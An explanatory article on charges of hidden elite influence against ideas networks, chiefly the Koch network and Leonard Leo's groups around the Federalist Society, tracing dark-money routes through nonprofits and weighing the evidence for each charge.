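# Accusations of hidden elite influence against ideas networks, from the Fabians to AI safety funders

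## What ideas networks are and what they are accused of

An ideas network is a set of donors, think tanks, training programmes and placed staff that tries to change policy over years by changing what influential people think. While a party seeks votes and a lobby presses for or against particular bills, an ideas network tries to influence the people who will one day draft the bills, advise ministers or sit as judges. Such networks exist on the left and the right, and their opponents have long accused them of hiding donors, capturing public institutions and plotting in secret. Since 2022, critics have brought similar charges against effective altruism and the donors who fund work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI).

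### How money becomes policy

Free-market networks took much of their method from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), he argued that intellectuals can seldom sway a popular vote or a decision of the moment, but have great power over longer periods because they shape public opinion. He called them "secondhand dealers in ideas", meaning people who pass on ideas for a living, whether or not the ideas are their own. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank, applied the lesson. Its leaders, Ralph Harris and Arthur Seldon, held long private lunches in their offices where guests could argue freely (Econlib, 2017).

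Richard Fink, for many years the top adviser to the American industrialist Charles Koch, turned Hayek's economics into a plan for donors. In *The Structure of Social Change*, an essay first published in a philanthropy magazine in 1996, Fink (2012) compared policy to a manufactured good that passes through three stages. University scholars supply the raw material, abstract theory. Think tanks turn the theory into proposals for real problems. Citizen activist groups then put the proposals into words that voters understand and build coalitions to press for them. Fink acknowledged that university research may produce nothing tangible for decades, that think tanks publish more than anyone could read, and that activists compromise too easily. He concluded that a donor should fund all three stages, since each is of little use without the others.

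Fink's chain leaves out the people who carry a proposal into a ministry or a legislator's office. To supply them, networks run seminars, internships and fellowships whose graduates go on to such jobs. For example, the Institute for Humane Studies ran a careers site while Fink sat on its board, and the site republished his essay alongside listings for jobs and internships. When an outside body recruits, trains or pays people who then work in government offices, the practice is called staff placement. KochDocs' *1996 “Structure of Social Change” by Koch Industries Executive VP Richard Fink* (2019), a page on a website hostile to Koch, points out that the essay also leaves out Koch's funding of politicians, whom his activist groups then press to adopt the policies.

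### The networks

London socialists founded the Fabian Society in 1884 and named it after a Roman general famous for delay. The society used permeation, bringing ideas into existing parties and offices instead of building a mass party.

Antony Fisher, the businessman behind the Institute of Economic Affairs, started the Atlas Network in 1981 to found and connect similar think tanks around the world. It gives training and small grants to its partners, which numbered 581 in 2024. Its British partners cluster in and around Tufton Street in Westminster.

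The Koch network consists of the foundations, think tanks and campaign groups that Charles Koch and his late brother David built with other wealthy donors. Those donors have met at seminars since 2003. *When Political Megadonors Join Forces* treats the seminars as a donor consortium, much like the Democracy Alliance on the left.

Conservative and libertarian law students founded the Federalist Society in 1982 to hold debates in law schools that they thought too liberal. It grew into a national network of lawyers, and Republican presidents have picked many of their judges from it.

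Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and some of its members prioritise AI risk. The main funder of work on that risk is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), a grant-making organisation with close ties to EA.

### Following one dollar

Many of the accusations depend on American nonprofit law. Limits on political activity generally tighten as the tax benefits grow, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022). Donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can take a deduction, but the law bars the charity from election campaigns and allows it only limited lobbying. Donors to a "social welfare" group under section 501(c)(4) get no charitable deduction. The group may lobby without limit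 for its cause, according to Chung's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025), and it may also campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates.

| Form | Role in elections | Charitable deduction for the donor | Donors' names in public records |
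|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | None | Yes | No, though the tax agency receives the names of large donors |
| Private foundation, a 501(c)(3) with one or a few funders | None | Yes | Yes, for large donors |
| Donor-advised fund, an account inside a public charity | None | Yes | No |
| Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Some | No | No, and since 2020 the tax agency does not routinely receive them either |
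| Super PAC | Unlimited independent spending | No | Yes, but only the immediate donor |

When a donor makes a large gift to her family's private foundation, the foundation's annual return, which is public, names her. If the foundation then grants the money to a donor-advised fund, its return lists the recipient as the fund's sponsor, the charity that runs it. The IRS (the federal tax agency) explains that the sponsor has legal control of the money once it is granted, but whoever set up the fund can still advise where it should go. The sponsor's own return lists all its grants together without matching them to individual funds, so the public returns do not link the donor to the grants her gift paid for.

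Sometimes even the recipient does not know who gave the money. *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?* (Flannery and Mittendorf, 2025) gives the example of Matthew Whitaker, an acting US attorney general. When a congressional committee asked him who had funded the nonprofit he used to work for, he said he did not know, because the money had come through a donor-advised fund.

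Next the sponsor makes a grant to a 501(c)(4), which gives to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the gift to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes it, but the report need only give "the name on the check", in the words of the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours stricter disclosure. A reader therefore sees the name of the 501(c)(4) but not where its money came from.

The law restricts the middle step of this route. A grant from a donor-advised fund to a body that is not a charity must serve a charitable purpose, and the sponsor must supervise how the recipient spends it; otherwise the sponsor owes tax, under the statute that CounselStack reproduces. Private foundations that give directly to a 501(c)(4) face a similar rule, as Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non Public Charity* (2024) explains. So the donor's money cannot lawfully reach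 the super PAC and must pay for something like research or public education. But it can free unrestricted money in the 501(c)(4)'s accounts, which can then go to the super PAC. Flannery and Mittendorf say only that charitable grants "arguably" have this effect. A chart with arrows running from a foundation to an attack advertisement therefore shows a financial relationship, but not that charitable money bought the advertisement.

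A donor who doesn't need the tax deduction can give directly to the 501(c)(4), and her name then never enters the public record. Shaw (2026), in *The Shell Game Donors Use to Hide Their Identities*, found that three super PACs close to congressional leaders took in about $44 million this way in the first quarter of 2026, through nonprofits that shared their leadership and staff. The super PAC aligned with the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, got 44% of its money from its sister nonprofit.

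Dark money is money spent to influence politics without its original donors appearing in public records. The term is informal, and USAFacts' *Dark money definition* notes that federal campaign law does not use it. Massoglia's *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion* (2025) counted at least $1.9 billion in the 2024 federal elections, of which $1.3 billion went to super PACs. About $1.2 billion of the total helped Democrats and $664 million helped Republicans. That count covers only election spending, but journalists often extend the term to anonymous gifts to think tanks, and conservatives have objected that they do so selectively. The Capital Research Center's *501(c)(4)s and the Etymology of “Dark Money”* (2021) argues that if secrecy makes money dark, the label should also cover donor-advised funds, which donors across the political spectrum use.

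Donors may choose donor-advised funds for the secrecy. Flannery and Mittendorf examined charities' electronic tax returns from 2020 to 2022 and found that sponsors of these funds supported politically engaged charities, meaning those that lobby or have affiliates active in campaigns, at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other givers. The rate was higher still at sponsors that drew more of their revenue from private foundations, which give up little except publicity by using such a fund. This pattern fits a wish to hide, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people rich enough to have a foundation care more about politics, and tax returns cannot show which is right.

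### The five charges

Five accusations recur against ideas networks, and critics tend to run them together. They need different proof.

The charge of hidden donors is the easiest to establish. A critic has to show that a group spent money to influence politics and that public records do not reveal the source of the money. Naming the donor is much harder and often takes a leak or a lawsuit. Most of this conduct is legal, and Massoglia says so plainly even though she wrote for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for fuller disclosure. It becomes illegal in what the Campaign Legal Center's *5 Ways Secret Money Makes Its Way into our Elections* calls straw-donor schemes, in which someone moves money into a shell company and has the company contribute it in its own name. Critics of the legal kind argue that voters cannot judge a message properly without knowing who paid for it. Donors answer that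 publicity exposes them to harassment, an argument that has had some success in American courts.

False independence is the charge that a think tank or expert poses as neutral while working for a funder. An undisclosed grant from a company with a stake in the question proves half of the charge. Accusers must also show that the money changed the conclusion, and the evidence for that is usually weak, because donors can look for scholars who already agree with them. A tobacco company that funds a lifelong opponent of regulation gives him a larger audience without changing his opinion, but that audience is still misled if it does not know about the grant. No general law requires a think tank to mention its funders when its staff appear on television.

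Capture means that a public body serves an outside interest instead of the public. To prove it against a network, a critic must show that the network helped put people in place, that those people made decisions in its favour, and that officials without the connection would have decided otherwise. Shared convictions are not enough, since every government appoints people who agree with it. Much of the work of putting people in place is lawful. Even a charity may press senators to confirm a judge, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation, because a federal judgeship is not an elective office.

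In regulatory capture, a firm or industry shapes the rules that bind it, often to shut out rivals. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) makes this kind of accusation against AI developers, their executives and investors, who gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The sum is good evidence that they tried to shape the rules, but evidence that they succeeded would have to come from the rules themselves.

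Manufactured public opinion, or astroturfing, means making a funded campaign look like spontaneous feeling. Paying organisers is not enough to qualify, since trade unions and charities do that too. The critic has to show that the sponsor hid its part and that the supporters were paid, invented or misled about what they were joining. Much of this is legal. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, notes that federal election rules do not cover payments to social media influencers, and that operatives buy established accounts, wipe their history and relaunch them under new names. He also describes a New York congressional primary in which rival super PACs with AI industry money ran advertisements about immigration and health care and never mentioned AI. Those groups had to identify themselves, but they kept their motive from voters.

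Secret planning is the gravest charge and the hardest to prove. Private meetings, such as the lunches at the Institute of Economic Affairs, are legal and ordinary. A critic would need documents or testimony showing that the participants agreed on a plan, that they concealed it, and that the plan, rather than luck or wider political change, brought about the result. A charge of secret planning that no evidence could count against is a conspiracy theory. The charge is especially hard to support against ideas networks because they often publish their strategies. Fink's, for example, appeared in a magazine that anyone could buy.

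### Why a patient strategy attracts suspicion

Unlike an elected politician, an ideas network seeks influence without winning votes, by persuading a few powerful people. Its defenders can fairly reply that universities, churches and newspapers shape policy in the same way, and that elected politicians remain free to ignore the advice. This reply is weaker when people from the network take posts from which voters cannot remove them, such as lifetime judgeships, or when politicians do not know who is paying the adviser.

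Decades of work also leave a record that is hard to follow. In 1984 Fink helped found the Citizens for a Sound Economy Foundation, which became the Americans for Prosperity Foundation in 2003. Organisations change their names for many reasons, but a reporter who discovers the link twenty years later will naturally wonder whether somebody meant to hide it.

People tend to look for a network's grants and guest lists only after a victory, such as when a court reverses an old precedent or a government adopts a think tank's budget. In hindsight, every seminar looks like a step towards that result. People overlook the seminars that led nowhere and the hundreds of think tanks whose papers changed nothing, so the network seems more powerful and more deliberate than it was.

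Disclosure rules can add to the delay even in a single election. Petry gives the example of Kentucky 4th PAC, a new super PAC that spent $6.5 million in the last weeks of a 2026 congressional primary. Its first donor report was not due until after the vote.

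## Money passed through layers of nonprofits: the Koch network

In their first decades in politics, Charles and David Koch gave mostly their own money, much of it openly. The brothers owned nearly all of Koch Industries, a Kansas conglomerate with oil refineries, pipelines and household brands. They helped found the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in 1977, and David ran for vice president on the Libertarian Party ticket in 1980. They faced serious accusations of secrecy only after they began pooling other rich people's money and sending it through nonprofits that did not name the donors.

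### From the seminars to the states

The pooling grew out of a 2003 seminar that drew thirteen people, according to *The Koch Effect* (2016), a study by the Harvard political scientists Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez. A decade later, more than 400 people were gathering twice a year at resorts under tight security, and guests paid at least $100,000. They heard talks on free-market ideas and political strategy, watched Republican candidates audition, and met privately with the heads of Koch organisations.

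Much of what outsiders know comes from leaks because the organisers kept the guest lists secret. In a 2011 recording included in ProPublica's guide to reporting on the brothers, they named 32 people and families who had each given over $1 million. In 2014 somebody found a schedule of donor meetings in a Palm Springs hotel room. *Clarence Thomas Secretly Participated in Koch Network Donor Events* (Kaplan, Elliott and Mierjeski, 2023) reported that the Supreme Court justice had attended at least two of the gatherings, although the network had brought several cases before his court. His attendance is a fair reason to question his impartiality, but it does not show that the network changed his vote.

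From 2011 a nonprofit called Freedom Partners collected much of the money. It was organized like a trade association, as a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, so its donors counted as members and it did not have to name them publicly. Koch Industries stated in 2013 that Freedom Partners was legally separate from the company. SourceWatch's *Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*, a page on a wiki critical of the network, says that Koch loyalists controlled it, which could be true even if the two were legally separate.

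Freedom Partners then made grants to other nonprofits, some of which ran campaigns while others mainly passed the money on. The most important intermediary was the Center to Protect Patient Rights, an Arizona 501(c)(4) that began in 2009 as an opponent of President Obama's health reform. Several groups added another layer by paying grants to limited-liability companies that the receiving nonprofits owned. The payer's tax return then listed an unfamiliar company name, and readers had to work out which nonprofit owned the company. The Washington Post found that this coalition had raised $400 million in 2012 and that its design shielded donors.

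Americans for Prosperity, the successor to Citizens for a Sound Economy, did much of the network's visible work. It ran advertisements, lobbied legislators and organised volunteers, and by 2015 it had paid directors in 34 states. The Kochs supplied only part of the network's money, and one regular seminar guest told a reporter that most of it came from other people.

In January 2015 network officials told donors that they planned to spend $889 million over the 2016 election cycle. Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez point out that this was more than twice what the Republican National Committee had spent in the previous presidential election. The comparison overstates the network's election spending, because the plan also covered research, education and policy campaigns. Officials later promised $300 million to $400 million for the 2018 midterms, but iNFOnews.ca noted that nobody could verify where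 the money went, since most of the groups were nonprofits.

### Mayer's article and the replies

The journalist Jane Mayer brought the brothers to wide public attention in August 2010 with *Covert Operations*, a New Yorker profile (Mayer, 2010). She argued that they had quietly paid for opposition to many of Obama's policies and helped build the Tea Party, the anti-tax protest movement that started in 2009. She also wrote that their libertarian views "dovetail" with the company's interests, and cited a Greenpeace report that they had far outspent ExxonMobil on groups fighting climate legislation. Koch Industries said that Greenpeace had distorted its environmental record. David Koch had already complained that the "radical press" exaggerated his family's influence.

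A company spokeswoman also denied that the company, the Koch foundations or the brothers had given any money "specifically to support the tea parties". That did not rule out general funding for groups that helped the Tea Party. The Texas organiser for Americans for Prosperity said David Koch chaired the board of the group, which published Tea Party talking points, directed people to protests and trained activists. Its advertisement for one training event described ordinary Americans as drowned out by lobbyists and special interests, and did not mention the corporate money behind the event.

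So the sponsor was at least partly hidden, but the protesters were real and sincere. Mayer's evidence that the Kochs started the movement comes mainly from an unnamed Republican consultant. Bruce Bartlett, a conservative economist who spoke on the record, said the Kochs were trying to "shape and control and channel" the uprising. Her evidence supports Bartlett's account, which describes something short of full astroturfing.

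The law professor Ilya Somin answered Mayer within days of publication in *Errors In Jane Mayer's New Yorker Article Attacking the Kochs* (Somin 2010). He disclosed that he was an unpaid adjunct scholar at Cato and had taken small payments from groups that the Kochs support. He called the charge of secrecy a myth, since the brothers had openly funded libertarian causes since the 1970s and a published history of the movement discussed them at length. He is right about the causes the brothers backed under their own names. But his examples do not cover the other seminar donors, or the nonprofits that took their money and did not have to name them. "Covert" was therefore a fair description of the pool the Kochs ran, though not of their support for think tanks.

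Somin also objected to the phrase "pro-corporate agenda". He argued that big companies often want subsidies, bailouts and rules that keep out competitors, all of which libertarians oppose. Later events support him. The network campaigned for years against the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that backs loans to foreign buyers of American goods and chiefly helps Boeing, Caterpillar and General Electric. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, wanted to keep the bank. Congress let the bank's lending lapse from June to December 2015. *Billionaires against Big Business* (Skocpol 2016) compared the Chamber's and the Koch network's ratings of members of Congress between 2007 and 2014, and found that the two groups' disagreements had widened.

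It is harder to tell whether the giving served the brothers' own company. Somin listed causes with no plausible benefit to an oil firm, such as drug legalisation and curbs on police abuse, and others that ran against its interests. For example, Koch-funded groups opposed car-industry bailouts, which help companies that sell fuel. He added that any broad ideology will match some of a large firm's interests by chance.

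Chance is a weak explanation in climate policy, where the owners of oil refineries paid for much of the opposition to limits on carbon. Americans for Prosperity asked politicians to pledge to oppose any climate law that raised government revenue, and 157 members of Congress had signed by mid-2015. A libertarian with no oil shares might well have opposed a carbon tax too, so the grants cannot show whether belief or profit came first. Mayer did not claim that profit was the only motive. But the brothers stood to gain, and people weighing the arguments of groups they funded had good reason to want to know that.

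### Two ballot measures in California

Two years after Mayer's article, a state regulator traced money through layers of nonprofits, transfer by transfer. In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 30, which raised income and sales taxes, and Proposition 32, which would have weakened the political power of unions. A political consultant raised money to oppose Proposition 30 and support Proposition 32. Donors could give to a campaign committee, which would report their names, or to Americans for Job Security, a Virginia 501(c)(4). The Virginia group would run "issue" advertisements without telling anyone how to vote, so state law did not require it to name its donors. The group raised $29 million from 150 donors.

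Less than 60 days before the election, the Virginia group concluded that its advertisements might now count as campaigning. It began giving its remaining money to the Center to Protect Patient Rights. It gave no instructions but hoped the Center would help on both measures. *In the Matter of Americans for Responsible Leadership* (Winuk, 2014), written for California's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), describes the payments.

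| Date in 2012 | Payer | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Americans for Job Security | Center to Protect Patient Rights | $4.05 million |
| 11 September | Center to Protect Patient Rights | American Future Fund | About $7 million |
| 11 September | American Future Fund | California Future Fund, a campaign committee | $4.08 million |
| 11 October | Americans for Job Security | Center to Protect Patient Rights | $14 million |
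| 12 October | Center to Protect Patient Rights | Americans for Responsible Leadership | $13 million |
| 15 October | Center to Protect Patient Rights | Americans for Responsible Leadership | $5 million |
| 15 October | Americans for Responsible Leadership | Small Business Action Committee, a campaign committee | $11 million |
| 19 October | Americans for Job Security | Center to Protect Patient Rights | $6.5 million |

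By 15 October the Center had paid out about $25 million but had received only $18 million from the Virginia group, so some of the money must have come from its other funds. Mixing funds this way makes it impossible to match a particular donor with an advertisement.

Because the Virginia group had not earmarked its gifts, California treated the Center as the original source of the money, and the disclosure rules did not apply to the 150 donors. The Center broke the law by leaving out its own name, and each campaign committee reported only the last nonprofit in its chain.

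Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, complained to the regulator in October 2012. Americans for Responsible Leadership refused to hand over its records, citing the First Amendment, and the state sued. The day before the election, Americans for Responsible Leadership named the two organisations its $11 million had come through. Voters passed the tax and rejected the union measure.

The case ended in what the FPPC (2013) announced as a record settlement, with a penalty of $1 million, or $500,000 for each of the two contributions. The FPPC accepted that the failures were "inadvertent, or at worst negligent" and agreed that the Center did not have to name any of its donors. State law also required the two campaign committees to give up the $15.08 million they had received. One had already closed and the other had less than $1 million in the bank, according to Political Law Briefing's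 *California Settles Case Involving Contributions to a Ballot Committee* (2013). By February 2014 the state had collected $300,000.

The FPPC called the Center the key nonprofit in the Koch brothers' dark money network in its announcement, and Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez also place it in the network's core, but the settlement doesn't mention the Kochs. The case shows that an organisation in the network twice hid the source of campaign money, in breach of state law, but not that either brother gave any of that money or knew where it was going.

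The Center's lawyer told the public radio station KVPR (2013) that the Center had acted in good faith. Grimes (2013) complained on a California news site that reporters had shown little interest in the $66 million that unions raised against Proposition 32. The unions did raise more money, but their side's donors were visible, including the California Teachers Association, which gave $20 million. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation later fought a separate California demand for charities' donor lists and won in the Supreme Court in 2021.

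### What the organisations did

Democrats made the brothers an election issue in 2014. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, called them un-American on the Senate floor that February and attacked them in many more speeches before the midterms. Charles Koch replied in the Wall Street Journal that his critics preferred attacking his character to debating ideas. In January 2016 Mayer published *Dark Money*, which extended her account to other wealthy families who had funded the American right.

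Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez thought this kind of criticism was misdirected. Reporters and politicians treated the network as a front for corporate election money, and drew charts of every group that had ever taken a Koch grant. One chart made the Chamber of Commerce look like part of the network, although the two were often at odds. The researchers counted only politically active organisations founded by the Kochs and run by leaders the Kochs had chosen. They then compared the budgets of the main national political organisations on the right in 2002 and 2014.

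Republican Party committees controlled 53% of the total in 2002 and 30% in 2014, while donor groups outside the party increased their share from 6% to 26%. Koch organisations accounted for about three-quarters of the combined budgets of the conservative groups founded between those years. These figures are rough because the researchers took the seminar pledges from press reports and could have counted a dollar twice if it passed from the seminars to Americans for Prosperity. They also found that the combined budgets of groups on the left had grown faster, by 75% compared with 29% on the right.

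They also traced the careers of 58 directors of Americans for Prosperity in the 15 states where it organised first. Two-thirds had previously worked in Republican campaigns or for Republican officeholders, and nearly a third later took such jobs. These directors knew which legislators mattered and how to put pressure on them. In Tennessee, Andrew Ogles helped to elect a large Republican majority in 2014, became the group's state director, and within months was leading a campaign of radio advertisements and door-knocking against those same legislators. The Republican governor's plan to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, failed in the legislature. Ogles did all this in public, so the charge of secrecy does not apply to it.

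The study partly supports the charge of manufactured opinion. Americans for Prosperity claimed about 2.5 million activists, but those activists did not elect its leaders, choose its issues or supply most of its money. Even if such an organisation reports its number of activists truthfully, a legislator may wrongly assume that they set its demands.

To test for an effect on policy, the researchers examined 2011 state laws restricting collective bargaining by public employees. Such laws passed in 12 of the 29 states where Americans for Prosperity had a paid director, but in only 3 of the 22 places where it had none (the count seems to include the District of Columbia). Public opinion in each state did not predict the result. After controlling for party control, union strength and unemployment, the researchers found that having a paid director was associated with a 28-percentage-point higher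 probability of a new law. That is a large difference, but the group may have chosen to hire where conservatives were already organised and likely to win. Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez call their evidence "suggestive" and note that other lobbies were pushing for the same laws.

### Stand Together

In May 2019 the network, by then called the Seminar Network, renamed itself Stand Together. Hohmann (2019) reported in the Washington Post article *The Koch Network Is Getting A New Name* that it had about 700 donors giving at least $100,000 a year. Freedom Partners closed, and Americans for Prosperity took charge of all political and policy work. Officials also replaced "network" with "philanthropic community", "investors" with "partners" and "seminars" with "summits".

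Brian Hooks, who ran the new organisation, insisted that this was "not a branding exercise" but a natural evolution. But in the same interview he said that the network had let other people define it for too many years. The organisation did do some substantive work. It was funding 140 community groups that worked on problems like addiction and homelessness. It had also worked with Van Jones, a liberal activist who had once protested outside a Koch donor conference, on a criminal justice law that President Trump signed in 2018. But the network still closely guarded its donors' identities. Truthdig's *Charles Koch's Cynical Rebranding Shouldn't Fool Anybody* dismissed the whole exercise.

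Charles Koch went further in November 2020. In a book with Hooks, which Goodkind (2020) covered in *Charles Koch looks back on his political legacy*, he wrote of his years of partisanship, "Boy, did we screw up!" He also congratulated Joe Biden and offered to work with him. His regret was largely about results. In an email quoted in the Washington Examiner's *'What a mess!': Charles Koch regrets stoking partisan division*, he judged the Tea Party largely unsuccessful because a Republican administration had just overseen record spending. Maclean and Graves (2022) refused to believe he had changed and accused the Washington Post of running a puff piece. Nancy MacLean had written a much-disputed book about the network, and Lisa Graves had investigated it for years.

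Its election spending since then supports the sceptics' view. Americans for Prosperity Action, the network's super PAC, reported $104.9 million of outside spending on the 2026 House and Senate races, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Americans for Prosperity Action*, a page built from federal filings up to 20 November. It supported only Republicans and opposed only Democrats. In the general-election races decided by then, 2% of its money had backed the winner. In October a group with ties to the network bought advertising for the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, as Lim (2026) reported in *Koch group spends big on ad blitz to help Tiffany in Wisconsin*.

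The network's philanthropy has grown too. In May 2026 TIME magazine listed Charles Koch and his son Chase among the "Titans" of philanthropy. In *Charles Koch & Chase Koch*, Elliott (2026) credited Stand Together with an unlikely coalition of business leaders, celebrities and community activists. Stand Together also backs "Be the People", a $250 million campaign to unite Americans. Organisers described the campaign to potential supporters as apolitical, according to Business Insider's *A Koch-funded group is tapping star marketers for a $250 million push*.

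Disclosure has improved in one respect, because the company's contributions to the super PAC are public. The super PAC's filings list Koch Inc. (formerly Koch Industries) and Stand Together Inc. as its two largest donors, but they still do not show who gave the money that came through Stand Together.

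## Choosing judges: the Federalist Society and the Marble Freedom Trust

Federal judges serve for life, so voters cannot remove them as they can the state legislators whom Americans for Prosperity lobbies. On 2 December 2026 the Senate confirmed the 300th judge of Donald Trump's two terms, a 35-year-old. Judges who joined the bench that month may still be deciding cases in the 2060s, according to Global Rift's *Trump Has 300 Judges. The Senate Is Still Confirming More* (2026). Most of Trump's appeals court judges have belonged to the Federalist Society, and critics accuse it of capturing the courts for secret donors. Much of their evidence concerns a separate set of organisations around Leonard Leo, for years the Society's executive vice president.

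### From student chapter to judgeship

The path often starts at law school, where the Society's student chapters invite speakers with opposing views to debate. Members meet professors, lawyers and judges who may later recommend or hire them. Some graduates then clerk for a federal judge, researching cases and drafting opinions for about a year. Judges pick their own clerks, and a Supreme Court clerkship is among the best credentials a young lawyer can have. Many future nominees go on to argue appeals for a state government or the Justice Department.

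When a federal court seat falls vacant, White House lawyers compile a shortlist. Senators from the state often have a say. Bloomberg Government's *Conservatives Push Ex-Cruz Aide to Be Tapped for Federal Court* describes the process in Texas, where a bipartisan panel screens applicants and the two senators interview the best and send names to the White House. The president's choice fills in a long Senate questionnaire about memberships, speeches and past work, then faces a committee hearing and needs a simple majority of the full Senate to be confirmed.

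Whitney Hermandorfer, the first appeals court nominee of Trump's second term, took this route. She clerked for Justices Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett, according to the Article III Project, a conservative group that campaigns for Trump's nominees. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's First Judicial Nominees Have Federalist Society Ties* (2025) found from the nominees' questionnaires that she and the four others in the first batch had joined the Society in law school or at the start of their careers.

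The Society has no formal role in choosing judges. It runs debates and conferences, and it officially takes no position on legal or policy questions, as The Gavel (2026), a newsletter from The Hill, noted. But Leo, one of its leaders, took leave from his job to advise the White House on confirming Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, and he had done similar work for President George W. Bush, according to an article on the website of the Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal legal group.

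Trump advertised the connection. He published a list of possible Supreme Court nominees in 2016, and Collins and Komatsu write in *How the conservative Federalist Society will affect the Supreme Court* that he promised judges "all picked by the Federalist Society". Don McGahn, his first White House counsel, joked to a Society audience in 2017 that Trump had not outsourced the choice of judges but insourced it, since McGahn was a member himself.

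Federalist Society members made up roughly half of Bush's appeals court appointments, according to a reference work from ABC-CLIO. Senate Democrats put the figure at 86% for Trump's appeals court nominees by May 2020. Such counts depend on what qualifies as a tie. In an early tally of Trump's lower-court nominees, at least 28 of 58 had been members, but 17 of the 18 appeals court nominees reported a "connection", according to an article carried by the Constitutional Accountability Center. *All Sitting Supreme Court Justices Have Been Involved With Federalist Society* (Del Guidice, 2017) reports a conservative nonprofit's finding that even the Court's liberals had some involvement, so the loosest definitions are almost uninformative.

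High membership among appointees does not prove that the Society chose any of them. Mike Fragoso, a former Republican Senate lawyer, said in the Washington Examiner's *Inside Trump's judicial machine as he takes tighter control of nominations* (2026) that smart, conservative young lawyers are "all in the Federalist Society". If he is right, a president who wanted conservative judges would appoint mostly members even if nobody at the Society advised him.

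### Leo's other organisations

The Society is legally separate from the groups that Leo runs or works with, which raise money, make grants and campaign for nominees.

| Organisation | Form | Main work | Leo's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federalist Society | 501(c)(3) | Debates, conferences, contacts between lawyers | Executive vice president for years, later co-chairman of the board |
| Concord Fund, formerly the Judicial Crisis Network | 501(c)(4) | Campaigns over judicial nominees | Close ally |
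| The 85 Fund | 501(c)(3) | Grants, and lawsuits over election rules | Close ally |
| Rule of Law Trust | 501(c)(4) | Grants to conservative groups | Leader |
| Marble Freedom Trust | 501(c)(4) | Grants to conservative groups | Chairman |
| CRC Advisors | Private company | Consulting | Chairman |

Critics treat the Federalist Society and the Marble Freedom Trust as one operation partly because the same people appear in both. Jonathan Bunch, a former vice president of the Society, sits on the Trust's board. An email released by the Justice Department invited allies to a conference call about a Trump nominee to the Supreme Court. It listed Leonard Leo and Bunch "of the Federalist Society" as speakers alongside Carrie Severino of the Judicial Crisis Network. According to the email, Severino's group and its partners would put pressure on Democratic senators. Two Society officers were helping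 to promote a nominee under the Society's name, which is hard to reconcile with neutrality, although the Society did not fund the campaign.

Kroll, Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *We Don't Talk About Leonard*, found that groups associated with Leo raised more than $600 million between 2014 and 2020, though the reporters could name only some of the donors. ProPublica also reported that nonprofits aligned with Leo had paid millions of dollars to businesses connected to him. Those payments raise the question of whether he profits personally, which is separate from whether the network controls judges.

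### The Seid gift

In August 2022 the New York Times reported that one donor had given about $1.6 billion to the Marble Freedom Trust. Many later accounts confuse the Trust with the Federalist Society, which did not receive the donation.

The donor was Barre Seid, then 90, who owned all of Tripp Lite, a Chicago maker of power strips and surge protectors, and had run it for more than half a century. A former employee described him to ProPublica as a libertarian-leaning conservative. He strongly disliked publicity. He may also have been the anonymous donor who pledged $20 million to George Mason University in 2016 to name its law school after Justice Antonin Scalia, a gift that Leo coordinated.

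The transfer took about a year, and reporters later reconstructed it from company records and tax filings:

1. In April 2020 Seid's plan began with the creation of the Marble Freedom Trust in Utah. Because it was a trust and not a corporation, it did not have to publish its name, directors or address.
2. Seid transferred all his shares in Tripp Lite to the Trust.
3. In February 2021 Tripp Lite filed its annual report with the state of Illinois. Somebody had crossed out Seid's typed name as an officer and written in Leo's by hand, according to reporting on the Election Law Blog.
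4. On 17 March 2021 the Trust sold the company to Eaton, a power equipment firm, for $1.65 billion.
5. By the end of April the Trust had granted $228.6 million to four other nonprofits.

Seid avoided capital gains tax on the company's rise in value by giving the shares to the Trust before the sale. The Trust owed none because a 501(c)(4) is exempt. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor at Loyola Marymount University, pointed out that he got no charitable deduction. Perez, Kroll and Elliott estimated in *Inside The Right's Historic Billion-Dollar Dark Money Transfer* that the arrangement saved up to $400 million, about a quarter of the sale price. Federal law has also exempted gifts to 501(c)(4)s from gift tax since 2015. Giving the shares to a charity would have saved the same capital gains tax and earned a deduction, but a charity could not have spent the money on elections.

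The Trust tried to keep Seid's name out of its tax return by withholding the name of the company, writing that "disclosing it would effectively disclose the identity of its donors". In *Massive dark money windfall*, a CNN investigation, Tolan, Devine and Griffin (2022) identified the company by matching dates. The return gave the date of the sale, and Eaton's filings with securities regulators showed that it had bought Tripp Lite that day. The return also recorded a $940,000 payment to the law firm that had represented Tripp Lite's sole shareholder. Seid had listed himself as the company's owner in old campaign donation records. The Lever and ProPublica confirmed the gift from documents they had obtained independently, and found no sign that anyone had broken the law.

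Two-thirds of the early grants, $153 million, went to the Rule of Law Trust, which Leo also leads. Another $59.1 million went to two groups that run donor-advised funds: $41.1 million to Donors Trust, which serves conservative and libertarian givers, and $18 million to the Schwab Charitable Fund. Public returns do not show where that money went next. The Concord Fund, the only one of the four known mainly for campaigns over judges, received $16.5 million, about 7% of the total.

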